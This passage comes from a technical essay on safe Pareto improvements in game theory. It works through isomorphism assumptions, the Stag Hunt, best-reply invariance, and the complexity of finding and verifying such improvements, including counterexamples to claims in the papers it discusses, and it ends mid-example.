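The proof first shows that all isomorphisms between two games use the same scale factors and constants. Take a player i whose payoffs in G are not all equal. Let m and M be her lowest and highest payoffs in G, and m' and M' her lowest and highest payoffs in G'. Because λᵢ is positive, every isomorphism sends her worst outcomes to her worst outcomes and her best to her best. Hence

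m = λᵢm' + cᵢ and M = λᵢM' + cᵢ,

and so λᵢ = (M − m)/(M' − m') and cᵢ = m − λᵢm'. Neither expression depends on the isomorphism. In the coordination game, for example, both isomorphisms have λᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = −0.5.

It follows that u'ᵢ(φ(a)) = u'ᵢ(ψ(a)) for any two isomorphisms φ and ψ and any outcome a, because both sides equal (uᵢ(a) − cᵢ)/λᵢ. If player i's payoffs in G are all equal, her payoffs in G' are too, so the equation holds trivially. Sauerberg and Oesterheld state this result separately in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* and use it to justify a definition of SPIs that mentions only one isomorphism. The result is enough to justify that definition because the players in their token games judge outcomes by the same payoffs they play for.

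Delegation requires another step, because u' contains the payoffs assigned to the representatives, while the original players judge the outcomes of both games by u. Suppose φ is Pareto-improving, and let ψ be another isomorphism. For any outcome a of G, there is exactly one outcome b of G with φ(b) = ψ(a). The outcomes a and b have the same payoffs in G, since for each player

uᵢ(b) = λᵢu'ᵢ(φ(b)) + cᵢ = λᵢu'ᵢ(ψ(a)) + cᵢ = uᵢ(a).

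(For a player whose payoffs in G are all equal, uᵢ(b) = uᵢ(a) needs no argument.) Since φ is Pareto-improving,

u(ψ(a)) = u(φ(b)) ≥ u(b) = u(a).

So ψ is Pareto-improving too. If φ makes some player strictly better off at b, then ψ makes the same player strictly better off at a, which may be a different outcome from b.

The following game shows how the gains can move between outcomes:

| | A | B | C | D |
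|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| **C** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B strictly dominate C and D, so the reduced game is the coordination game from before. Suppose the original players restrict their representatives to C and D and assign them payoffs of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If A corresponds to C and B to D, the original players gain nothing from (A, A), but from (B, B) they each get 2 instead of 1. If A corresponds to D and B to C, they gain from (A, A) and not from (B, B). Neither isomorphism ever lowers a payoff. (In this game the original players would do even better to order D outright.)

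Lemma 4 also means that we need to test only one of the 10! (more than 3.6 million) isomorphisms between a coordination game with ten interchangeable actions and a copy of itself.

The lemma lets us prove safety under the joint version. If one isomorphism is Pareto-improving, then for all the original players, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a. Φ is then a Pareto-improving correspondence, so G' is a safe Pareto improvement on G. The fixed version implies the joint one, so the same conclusion follows from it.

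### How separate isomorphisms break the guarantee

This argument doesn't carry over to the separate version, because I(a) can contain outcomes that are not the image of a under any isomorphism. The following counterexample is not taken from the three papers. In the coordination game, G' adds 0.5 to every payoff of G, and both isomorphisms are Pareto-improving. But I(A, A) contains (A', B'), which combines Player 1's action under one isomorphism with Player 2's action under the other. Both players get 1 in (A, A) but only 0.5 in (A', B').

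This correspondence fails to prove that G' is safe, but that doesn't show that G' is unsafe. To show that, we need representatives who satisfy both the separate version and Assumption 1 but would produce this pair of outcomes. We can get them by modifying the representatives who follow a book. Those representatives all used the same rule to choose among several possible translations of a game into the book. Suppose instead that each has her own rule, which depends only on the reduced game.

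Both books recommend action 1 on the page for the coordination game. In G, both representatives translate action 1 as A. In G', Player 1's representative translates it as A' and Player 2's translates it as B'. Each representative has followed some isomorphism, so the separate version holds. Assumption 1 also holds, because removing a strictly dominated action does not change the reduced game. However, the representatives' actions match in G but not in G', so G' is not a safe Pareto improvement on G.

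The same thing can happen when the players' interests conflict. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for any two actions, some isomorphism maps one to the other, so the separate version rules out none of the copy's nine outcomes. If every payoff in the copy is 0.5 higher, a player who would have won the original and got 1 might lose the copy and get −0.5. Under the joint version, the same player would also win the copy and get 1.5.

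A larger bonus would make the change safe. If the payoffs in every outcome were at least 1 higher in G' than in G, even a mismatch in G' would be as good as a match in G. But then the uninformative correspondence would be enough to prove safety, and we would not need an assumption about isomorphic games.

We can also restore the guarantee in the coordination game by assuming that the representatives play an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. This excludes the mismatches in G', so (A, A) can correspond only to (A', A') or (B', B'). Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss an assumption of this kind in their 2025 paper but find it questionable in games with several equilibria, such as this one. The assumption would not help in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because every equilibrium involves randomizing.

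The separate version describes some representatives better than the other two. Two programs that look only at the payoffs have no reason to prefer A to B, so each must break the tie randomly or by a convention about names. If they share a convention in G but not in G', they will coordinate in G and fail in G', like the two people who could match on "heads" but not on an unfamiliar symbol. The joint version assumes this doesn't happen. Original players who rely on that assumption in a game with interchangeable actions should make sure their representatives break ties the same way in both games, for example by publishing one translation between the old and new actions for both representatives to use.

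The 2025 paper's example of an SPI is unaffected, because there is only one isomorphism between its versions of Chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that the differences from the 2022 assumption do not matter for the complexity result they reuse from that paper, since the games in the result's proof have no interchangeable actions. Their proof that simple inference rules suffice does not seem to require the separate version either. For isomorphic games, the proof relies on I linking every outcome in a block of G to every outcome in the matching block of G', and the joint version also has this property, with smaller blocks.

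### When the three versions agree

If there is only one isomorphism φ from G to G', then Π(G') = φ(Π(G)) with certainty under each version of the assumption. This applies to the Demand Game and any other game whose reduced form has no interchangeable actions.

The joint and separate versions also agree whenever combining one player's part of an isomorphism with another player's part of a different isomorphism always gives an isomorphism. This holds if only one player has interchangeable actions. In the Demand Game with the duplicate action DM', for example, Aliceland can give its commission two copies of DL. There are then two isomorphisms, which differ only in which copy stands for DM and which for DM'. Under both the joint and separate versions, (DM, RM) corresponds to an outcome in which Alice's commission plays one of the copies and Bob's plays RL. The two copies have the same true payoffs,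 so Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia 0 whichever copy is played, and the new game is safe under all three versions.

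## Correspondences between games that are not isomorphic

Assumption 2 relates two games only if their payoffs match up to scale factors and constants. If someone raises one of Aliceland's payoffs in Chicken by 0.01, the old and new games are not isomorphic, and the assumption implies nothing about how play in one relates to play in the other. We can still compare some games that are not isomorphic, for example when we make cooperation compulsory in the Prisoner's Dilemma or remove duplicate actions. But if two games are merely similar and both have several plausible outcomes, we need a further assumption about how representatives respond when their incentives change.

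### Looser correspondences and broader assumptions

A correspondence that links outcomes to larger sets is weaker, because it claims less about the representatives. An assumption such as Assumption 2 gives a correspondence for every pair of games that meets some condition. Relaxing the condition makes the assumption stronger, because it covers more pairs, so fewer kinds of representatives satisfy it. For example, "similar games are played in matching ways" claims more than "isomorphic games are played in matching ways", although it sounds more modest.

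An assumption with a broader condition can compensate by giving looser correspondences between outcomes, as Assumption 4 of Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper does. Best-reply invariance, an older idea from the theory of equilibrium selection, covers many more pairs of games than Assumption 2 but still matches outcomes one to one.

### Making one action more attractive

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate Assumption 4 with a Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating on something risky but can settle for a safer result. Each player chooses H to try for the better result or L to take the safer one. Player 1 chooses the row.

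| First game | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **L** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| Second game | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **L** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

The two games are not isomorphic, because the gaps between Player 1's payoffs are not in the same proportion. Player 1's three highest payoffs are 8, 7 and 4 in the first game and 9, 7 and 4 in the second.

Every payoff change from the first game to the second makes H more attractive relative to L. Player 1 gets 1 more from H whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1 more from H if Player 1 plays L, and 1 less from L if Player 1 plays H. In the first game, H gives a player a higher expected payoff than L if she thinks the other will play H with probability above 7/11. In the second game, this threshold is 6/11 for both players. So it seems reasonable that a player who would choose H in the first game would also choose it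 in the second, while one who would choose L might switch.

Assumption 4 generalizes this to other two-player games with two actions each. It has two conditions:

1. In both games, (H, H) and (L, L) are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse, and (H, H) is better for both players than (L, L).
2. Whatever the other player does, H pays each player at least as much in G' as in G, and L pays no more.

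Then G ∼Φ G', where under Φ, each player who chose H in G must choose H in G', and each player who chose L in G may choose either action in G'.

Harsanyi and Selten used a similar condition as one of their axioms for risk dominance, their measure of which of two equilibria is less risky. If one equilibrium risk-dominates another, it still does so after it becomes more attractive to a player and all other payoffs stay the same (van Damme 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*). In games like these, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the first Stag Hunt, each player loses 4 by deviating alone from (H, H) and 7 by deviating alone from (L, L), so (L, L) risk-dominates (H, H) with a product of 49 against 16.

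Representatives satisfy Assumption 4 if they always choose the less risky equilibrium, or if they always choose the one that is better for both players. A representative who cares about equality may violate it. She might play H in the first game, where (H, H) gives each player 8, but prefer the equal payoffs of (L, L) in the second, where (H, H) gives the players 9 and 8.

### Why Assumption 4 alone does not make a change safe

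The next table lists the payoffs that each outcome of the first game could lead to in the second. The last column adds Assumption 3, discussed below, which says that the representatives play an equilibrium.

| Outcome of the first game | Payoffs | Under Assumption 4 | Under Assumptions 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | 8, 8 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
| (H, L) | 0, 4 | 9, 8 or 1, 3 | never occurs |
| (L, H) | 4, 0 | 9, 8 or 4, 1 | never occurs |
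| (L, L) | 7, 7 | any of the four | 9, 8 or 7, 7 |

Under Assumption 4 alone, both players can end up worse off in the second game. If they would have played (L, L) in the first game and only Player 2 switches to H in the second, their payoffs drop from 7 each to 4 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2. If only Player 1 switches, they get 1 and 3, respectively. Player 2 is also worse off if the outcome is (H, L) in both games, because his payoff falls from 4 to 3.

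This can happen with sensible representatives. Suppose each representative plays H only if the probability of cooperation required to make H the better choice is below a threshold, which is 0.5 for Player 1's representative and 0.6 for Player 2's. In the first game, the required probability is 7/11, or about 0.64, so both play L. In the second, it is 6/11, or about 0.55, so only Player 2's representative plays H. Both representatives obey Assumption 4, since the changes it covers never raise the required probability. They can also satisfy Assumptions 1 and 2, because rescaling a player's payoffs does not affect this probability and they can remove dominated actions before calculating it. The second game is therefore unsafe under these three assumptions together.

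Assumption 4 can never prove a change safe on its own, whatever the payoffs. Whenever it applies, it allows (L, L) in G to become (H, L) in G'. Player 1 gets less from (H, L) than from (L, L) in G', because (L, L) is a strict equilibrium of that game. Her payoff from (L, L) is no higher in G' than in G, so the change leaves her worse off.

Assumption 4 doesn't settle how players act in a family of games from van Damme's chapter. Both players get 4 if they cooperate and x if they both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets x + 1. For x between 0 and 3, lowering x makes cooperation more attractive in the sense of Assumption 4. The assumption therefore implies that each player has a cutoff, cooperating when x is below it and playing safe when x is above it. However, it doesn't determine where the cutoffs are or require them to be the same, and if they differ,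 the players fail to coordinate whenever x is between them. Van Damme describes a model he developed with Hans Carlsson in which each player observes x with a slight error. Both players then end up with the same cutoff, 3/2, which is also where the risk-dominant equilibrium switches from cooperation to safe play.

### Adding equilibrium play

Assumption 3 rules out failures to coordinate. If G has at least one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, then

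G ∼Φ G, where Φ(a) = {a} if a is an equilibrium and Φ(a) = ∅ otherwise.

This correspondence links a game to itself and only excludes outcomes. Assumption 4 links two different games, so we cannot use the intersection rule to combine the two correspondences directly. Instead, we chain three correspondences: Assumption 3 for the first Stag Hunt, Assumption 4 from the first to the second, and Assumption 3 for the second.

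The chain links (H, H) in the first game to (H, H) in the second, and (L, L) to either equilibrium of the second, as in the last column of the table. The payoffs for (H, H) change from 8 and 8 to 9 and 8, while those for (L, L) either stay at 7 and 7 or become 9 and 8. Every pair passes the Φ* test, so the second game is a safe Pareto improvement on the first.

The argument requires (L, L) to still give each player a payoff of 7. Assumption 4 would also allow a payoff of 6 each, since this makes L less attractive, but then representatives who play (L, L) in both games would each get 1 less. For any pair of games that Assumption 4 covers, the two assumptions together imply safety exactly when (L, L) gives each player the same payoff in both games.

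Suppose we add 1 to every payoff in the second game. Assumption 4 no longer applies directly, because L now gives higher payoffs than in the first game. But the new game is isomorphic to the second one, so Assumption 2 lets us extend the chain of correspondences to it. Payoffs of 7 and 7 in the first game then become 8 and 8 or 10 and 9, and payoffs of 8 and 8 become 10 and 9. Both players are better off, whichever equilibrium they would have played in the first game.

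The Stag Hunt pair fits neither kind of improvement that Sauerberg and Oesterheld define in their November 2026 paper, since the games are not isomorphic and some outcomes of the second are worse than some of the first. Original players who can dictate actions would not need Assumption 4 here, because (H, H) gives each player the highest payoff available in every game the assumption covers, so ordering both representatives to play H is already safe. The assumption is more useful to an outsider who can change the payoffs but cannot tell the players what to do, such as the friend who chooses a game for Alice and Bob.

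### Doubts about equilibrium play

Oesterheld and Conitzer regard Assumption 3 as somewhat orthodox and include it mainly as an illustration, though they have doubts about games with several equilibria. In such games, a player's equilibrium action is best only if the other player aims for the same equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a rational player chooses whichever of L and H they expect the other to play. If the two players' expectations differ, they end up outside equilibrium even though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

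Experiments give some reason for concern. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a coordination game with two strict equilibria, one of which was better for the players and less risky. Only half of the subjects chose that equilibrium's action. If such subjects were paired at random, about half of the pairs would fail to coordinate. Representatives might do better than these subjects, but the Stag Hunt is harder in one respect, because its better equilibrium is the riskier one.

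*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyzes populations of learners who occasionally make errors. In this kind of conflict, where one equilibrium pays more and the other gives better protection against a mismatch, the learners' attitude to risk determines which they play in the long run. If one equilibrium has both advantages, they settle on it whatever their attitude to risk. Assumptions 3 and 4 do not require the original players to know which equilibrium the representatives would choose. But if the representatives became more cautious between the two games, they might move from H to L, contrary to Assumption 4.

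Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that an outcome correspondence relates definite outcomes, so it cannot represent players randomizing with certain probabilities. They therefore restrict Assumption 3 to equilibria without randomization, and to games that have one. They acknowledge that this makes the assumption even less plausible. One could instead add each relevant mixed strategy to the game as a separate action, but they consider this cumbersome.

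The restriction matters in the Stag Hunt, which also has an equilibrium in which each player plays H with probability 7/11. Representatives who play this equilibrium fail to coordinate with probability 56/121, or about 46%. Assumption 3 rules out these failures, even though they are consistent with Nash equilibrium play.

Mixed equilibria also conflict with Assumption 4. In the second game, the corresponding probability of playing H is only 6/11, so H becomes less common although it is more attractive. This happens because each player's probability has to make the other player indifferent, which now takes less cooperation. If the representatives play the mixed equilibrium in both games, Player 1's expected payoff rises from 56/11 to 59/11, but Player 2's falls from 56/11 to 53/11, so the supposedly safe change makes Player 2 worse off on average.

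### Games with the same best replies

Under best-reply invariance, representatives play two games in the same way if, for any belief about the other players, the same actions are best in both. Isomorphic games have matching best replies, so the principle covers every pair that Assumption 2 covers and many others, including pairs that are not isomorphic.

We can generate some of the additional pairs by changing one term in the definition of an isomorphism, the constant cᵢ. If we leave the actions' names alone, two games have the same best replies whenever

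uᵢ(a) = λᵢu'ᵢ(a) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where the added term may now depend on what the other players do. Player i cannot affect this term, so it cancels when she compares her own actions.

Some results suggest that this is a natural place to stop. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer consider transformations that compute each new payoff from the same player's old payoff in the same outcome. They prove that, among these, only transformations of the form above preserve best replies in every game, and only they preserve Nash equilibria in every game. They also suggest that agents might treat equivalent games alike because a familiar game can serve as a precedent for a new one, so that everyone knows what to expect.

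Some pairs of games share best replies without being related by this formula. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) gives a three-action example in which both players have the same payoff table. The rows are a player's own actions, the columns are the opponent's, and x and y are any positive numbers.

| Own action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
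| **1** | x | −x | −2x |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −2y | −y | y |

Changing x rescales the whole first row, so it does not affect whether action 1 beats action 2, which always pays 0. The same is true of y and action 3. Actions 1 and 3 never both beat action 2 under the same belief, so best replies do not depend on x or y. But the players get x each if both choose action 1, and y each if both choose action 3. They both prefer the first equilibrium if x = 2 and y = 1, and the second if x = 1 and y = 2. Best-reply invariance nevertheless requires them to play both games the same way.

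The same reversal can occur in the first Stag Hunt. Suppose we lower each player's payoff by 5 whenever the other plays H:

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 3, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **L** | −1, 0 | 7, 7 |

H is still the better choice exactly when the other player cooperates with a probability above 7/11. But both players used to get more from (H, H) than from (L, L), 8 against 7, and now they get less, 3 against 7. Representatives who choose the equilibrium that is better for both would therefore switch from H to L, although their best replies have not changed. If we lowered only Player 1's payoffs, (H, H) would give the players 3 and 8, and only Player 1 would switch to preferring (L, L).

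Harsanyi and Selten's own theory makes this switch. Van Damme explains that they adopted best-reply invariance as an axiom for risk dominance, which favors (L, L) in both games. But their full theory gives priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, so it is not best-reply invariant. In 1995, Harsanyi proposed dropping such payoff comparisons.

Other theorists still use best replies to decide which games are equivalent. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) relates a game to larger games that contain it and obtains a stronger invariance principle by requiring best replies to match only within the smaller game.

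### Unsafe changes that preserve best replies

The last example lowers payoffs, which is no improvement, so it does not show that best-reply invariance can mislead someone looking for a safe change. Suppose instead that a sponsor pays Player 1 a bonus of 3 whenever Player 2 plays L in the first Stag Hunt. (H, H) still gives each player 8, while (L, L) now gives Player 1 10 and Player 2 7. No payoff has fallen and the best replies are the same, so best-reply invariance implies that the bonus is safe.

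Representatives who follow Harsanyi and Selten's theory would choose (H, H) without the bonus, because it is better for both players. With the bonus, Player 1 prefers (L, L) and Player 2 prefers (H, H), so the representatives would use risk dominance instead and choose (L, L). Player 1's bonus therefore lowers Player 2's payoff from 8 to 7.

Even a change that treats both players alike can be harmful if the representatives can talk before they play. Suppose each player gets 4 more whenever the other plays H:

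| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 12, 12 | 0, 8 |
| **L** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the first Stag Hunt, a player who intends to play L gets 7 if the other also plays L and 4 if the other plays H. She therefore has no reason to say that she will play H, so an announcement of H is believable. In the new game, she gets 8 if the other plays H and 7 if the other plays L, so she wants the other to play H whatever she intends to do. The economist Robert Aumann argued that announcements in such a game cannot create trust, because a player would make the same announcement whether she intended to play H or L.

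Representatives who play H only after a believable announcement might then play (H, H) in the first game and (L, L) in the new one. Both players would get 7 instead of 8, although no payoff fell, best replies did not change, and the advantage of (H, H) over (L, L) grew.

An isomorphism rules out changes of this kind because it preserves each player's ranking of all the outcomes. Best replies depend only on how a player compares her own actions when the others' actions are fixed, not on what she wants the others to do. The original players can therefore rely on best-reply invariance only if their representatives ignore their preferences about each other's actions, both when they choose between equilibria and when they decide whether to believe each other.

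## What can be proved from a set of correspondence assumptions

To prove a new game safe, the original players combine correspondences until they get one that links each outcome only to outcomes at least as good. If they don't find one, there may be no proof, or they may have missed it. Under the two standard assumptions, every proof has the same simple form, so we know what to look for. Under other assumptions, a new game can be safe even though the usual rules can't be used to prove it.

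### The form of a proof from the standard assumptions

Apart from the uninformative correspondence, such a proof has three kinds of steps. It can remove a dominated action (Assumption 1), add one (Assumption 1 inverted), or pass to an isomorphic game (Assumption 2). A proof could alternate between these many times, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show in Lemma 21 of their 2022 paper that it never has to. We can rearrange any chain of such steps into three stages:

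1. Remove dominated actions until none are left.
2. Apply one isomorphism.
3. Add dominated actions, if the new game has any.

We rearrange the chain by swapping neighboring steps. Suppose the chain adds an action a and then removes a different action d. Both are strictly dominated in the game that contains both, and each stays dominated when the other is removed, which is also why the order of removal does not matter. So we can remove d first and then add a. If a and d are the same action, the two steps cancel out. Repeated swaps move every addition after every removal.

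Assumption 2 covers only reduced games, so the steps between two isomorphisms start and end with a reduced game. After the swaps, these steps include no removals, because the first game has no dominated actions, and no additions, because an addition would leave a dominated action in the last game. The two isomorphisms are therefore next to each other and combine into one.

The proof for the Demand Game needs only the first two stages. The proof for the Complicated Temptation Game also needs the third, because Player 2's robot keeps its dominated actions C1 and C2. If all the original players can change their instructions, the third stage is never necessary, since they can have their representatives play the reduced version of the new game directly.

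### Two kinds of safe Pareto improvement

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also allow the uninformative correspondence as a step, and classify everything that the standard assumptions can prove. Let H and H' be the reduced forms of G and G'. Then G' is an SPI on G exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Isomorphism SPI:** some isomorphism from H to H' lowers no original player's payoff in any outcome and raises someone's payoff in at least one.
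- **Simple SPI:** every outcome of H' is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of H, and for some outcome of H, every outcome of H' is better for at least one player.

The example of representatives who follow a book shows why there is no third kind. If H and H' are not isomorphic, the two games are on different pages, and the advice on one page does not limit the advice on the other. The representatives might reach any outcome of H and any outcome of H', so G' is safe only if every outcome of H' is at least as good as every outcome of H. If H and H' are isomorphic, they share a page, which could recommend any outcome, so G' is safe only if each outcome of H' is at least as good as its counterpart in H.

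Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate an isomorphism SPI with a contract negotiation. Alice and Bob each make a low, medium or high demand. Alice, who is a lawyer, can also put loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but costs flexibility. By default, loopholes are a dominant choice for Alice, so Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a complicated contract. The table shows the payoffs without and with her promise, Alice's first:

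| Alice ↓ / Bob → | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **High** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Every payoff rises by 1, so the promise is safe whatever demands the two would have made. (The published payoffs contain a slip. Once Alice gives up loopholes, Bob gets exactly the same from simple and complicated contracts, so strict dominance does not remove the simple ones. The argument works if insisting on a simple contract then costs Bob a little, say 0.5.)

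### The cost of finding a new game

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. Computer scientists call such algorithms fast. A problem is in NP if a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for solving it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

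Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether new instructions can give an SPI that follows from the standard assumptions, even with two players. They leave out the trivial case in which the new game has the same reduced form as the old one. The problem stays NP-complete if the improvement has to be strict or if only one player can change her instructions.

The form of the proofs suggests a method of searching for safe Pareto improvements. The first step is to reduce the game, which is fast. The second is to match each player's remaining actions one-to-one with actions of the original game, and check whether replacing the remaining actions with their matches makes any outcome worse for an original player. If it doesn't, the representatives are given the same payoffs for the matched actions as they had for the actions being replaced.

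In the Demand Game, each country has two actions left and needs two different stand-ins for them, chosen from its four actions. This gives 12 choices for each country and 144 combinations. Only two combinations make nobody worse off. One leaves every action as it is, and the other replaces DM with DL and RM with RL. So the SPI from the first section is the only one of its kind, apart from versions that rescale the assigned payoffs or include extra dominated actions.

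If the players have m actions in total and l of them survive the reduction, the search takes time of order mˡ. With 100 actions for each of two players and two surviving actions each, there are about 98 million combinations, which a computer can check. With ten surviving actions each, there are about 4 × 10³⁹. The search time therefore depends much more on the size of the reduced game than on the size of the original.

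When only one player changes her instructions, the method also requires checking that the other players' true payoffs already match, up to a scale factor and a constant, and that the new game reduces to the intended one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer translate subgraph isomorphism, a known NP-complete problem, into a search for an SPI, which shows that no method for this search is likely to be fast in every case. Subgraph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether a large network contains a copy of a small one, meaning that each node of the small network can be assigned to a different node of the large one so that linked nodes go to linked nodes.

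The game has one block of outcomes for each network, and only the small network's block survives the removal of dominated actions. Within a block, Player 1 gets 1 from the outcome (i, j) if a link runs from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise. An SPI must not turn a 1 into a 0, so it has to map links to links. Other payoffs make both players' actions follow the same assignment of nodes and rule out SPIs unrelated to the networks.

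These results assume that the input is a full payoff table. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is harder when a compact formula describes the game instead. Listing all the SPIs on a game may also be impractical, because their number can grow exponentially.

The search is often easier in token games, where the original players decide what each combination of announcements will lead to, so they don't need to fit the new outcomes into the grid of existing actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that whether a token game gives an SPI can be decided in polynomial time if announcements can lead to lotteries over outcomes. If each combination of announcements has to lead to a single outcome, polynomial time is still enough for any fixed number of players. An isomorphism leaves only a scale factor and a constant to choose for each player, and a few payoffs determine both. The problem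 is NP-hard when a single player commits to replace the action she would have taken by default.

### Bans on actions

In the contract example, Alice promises not to take some of her actions. Nobody assigns new payoffs, so the players have to find out whether the remaining game matches the original one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking a given ban is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Researchers commonly believe that this problem is neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete. The result holds even with two players and a ban on a single action.

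Banning one action can matter so much because it may change which other actions are dominated. For any two games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a larger game that includes the action to be banned. Apart from some auxiliary actions and a small bonus for everyone, this game reduces to the first game without the ban and to the second with it. The ban is then an SPI exactly when the two games are isomorphic.

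The hard part is finding the right match between actions. Players who design new payoffs already know which new action stands for which old one, but after a ban they have to work this out. Finding the match is easy if one player's payoffs in the reduced game are all different, because an isomorphism preserves their order and sorting them leaves only one possible match. Checking for a simple SPI is also fast, since it requires no match.

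Finding a suitable ban is NP-complete, even if only one player gives up actions. If we limit the number of banned actions, there are few enough candidates to check each one, so the problem is again only as hard as graph isomorphism. The same results hold for bans that only need to be safe for Player 1.

### Games as variables and correspondences as constraints

The original players may have other information about their representatives, such as how the representatives settled similar disputes. To cover any assumptions based on such information, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) treat each game as a variable whose possible values are its outcomes. Each correspondence is a constraint that allows some pairs of values and forbids others. Computer scientists have long studied such systems, including sudoku, as constraint satisfaction problems.

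An assignment gives every game one outcome, and it is satisfying if it violates no constraint. Each satisfying assignment is one admissible Π, meaning one way the representatives might play. A new game G' is safe relative to G if the outcome of G' is at least as good as the outcome of G in every satisfying assignment. A proof of safety therefore has to cover all satisfying assignments, whereas solving an ordinary constraint problem only requires finding one.

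One assignment that satisfies the assumptions and leaves someone worse off is enough to prove a change unsafe, but such an assignment can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a change is safe is co-NP-complete, so deciding whether it could do harm is NP-complete. This remains true even if the assumptions include everything that follows from Assumptions 1 and 2, some representatives satisfy all the assumptions, and every game is small.

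In Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof, two players coordinate on one of two outcomes of a game G, with payoffs (4, 0) or (2, 1). The new game gives them (3, 2) for certain. The change is safe only if the representatives would never reach (4, 0) in G, because Player 1 would then get 3 instead of 4. Correspondences with other games determine whether they could reach (4, 0), and Oesterheld and Conitzer choose these correspondences so that they could exactly when a given constraint problem has a solution.

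The other games are also coordination games, in which the representatives are sure to coordinate but could do so in several ways. Payoffs alone would hardly justify detailed beliefs about how coordination in one game relates to coordination in another, but Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that knowledge of focal points might justify them.

### What chaining and intersecting can miss

The rules for deriving correspondences never lead from true assumptions to a false conclusion, but they can miss some true conclusions. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example from the computer scientist Ugo Montanari, in which the task is to color four points with three colors so that no two share a color. This is impossible because there are more points than colors.

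We can build the puzzle into a game G with possible payoffs (4, 0) and (2, 1). Add four games, each with the possible outcomes red, green, blue and blank. Suppose that if G results in (4, 0), the four games all result in different colors, and if G results in (2, 1), all four are blank. There are only three colors, so (4, 0) can never occur. G therefore always results in (2, 1), and replacing it with a certain (3, 2) is safe.

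We cannot derive this from the rules. Suppose the first of the four games results in red. If we chain from the first game to the second through the third, the third must result in green or blue, so the second can still result in red, green or blue. The direct correspondence between the first and second games already excludes red, so intersecting it with the chain adds nothing. Other chains also add nothing, because the contradiction appears only when we consider all four games together.

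Adding a rule that applies to four games at once would solve this puzzle, but not the puzzle with five points and four colors. Oesterheld and Conitzer use such puzzles to show that no set of rules is complete if each rule can use only a limited number of correspondences.

There is also a general reason to expect the rules to miss some true conclusions. Each correspondence can be drawn as a grid with a tick for each pair of outcomes that may correspond, and every useful application of the rules removes at least one tick. With n games of at most m outcomes each, there are at most n²m² ticks, so the process finishes in polynomial time. If it always found every true conclusion, it would solve a co-NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

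### Max-closed correspondences

The rules are more powerful if the correspondences have a property called max-closedness. To define it, we order each game's outcomes from lowest to highest. The order need not depend on payoffs, but it must be the same in every correspondence involving that game. A correspondence is max-closed if, whenever it links x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂, it also links the higher of x₁ and x₂ to the higher of y₁ and y₂. A set of correspondences is max-closed if some choice of orders makes all of them max-closed.

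For example, suppose two games each have the outcomes A and B, and we know only that their results differ. The correspondence then links A in each game to B in the other. If B is ranked higher in both games, the condition fails because the two higher outcomes are both B, and B is not linked to B. If we reverse the order in the second game, the condition holds because the higher outcomes are B and A, which are linked. If we add a third game with the same two outcomes, and its result must differ from both of the others, no choice of orders works, because its higher outcome would have to be neither A nor B.

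Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Assumptions 1 to 4 always give a max-closed set. Assumption 3 (equilibrium play) links each outcome only to itself, so any order of the outcomes works. For Assumption 2, we give isomorphic games matching orders and keep interchangeable outcomes next to each other. For Assumption 1, a game inherits the order of its reduced form, with the removed outcomes at the bottom. Assumption 4, which concerns games where H becomes more attractive, works with the order (H, H), (L, L), (L, H), (H, L) from highest to lowest.

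In Theorem 4 of the 2025 paper, they state that the rules yield every true conclusion whenever the correspondences are max-closed. This is not correct in general. The following counterexample is not in their paper. Game P has the outcomes a and b, game Q has c and d, and games R and S each have 1, 2 and 3. The assumptions are:

- If P results in a, then R and S each result in 1 or 2.
- If Q results in c, then R and S each result in 1 or 3.
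- R and S do not both result in 1.

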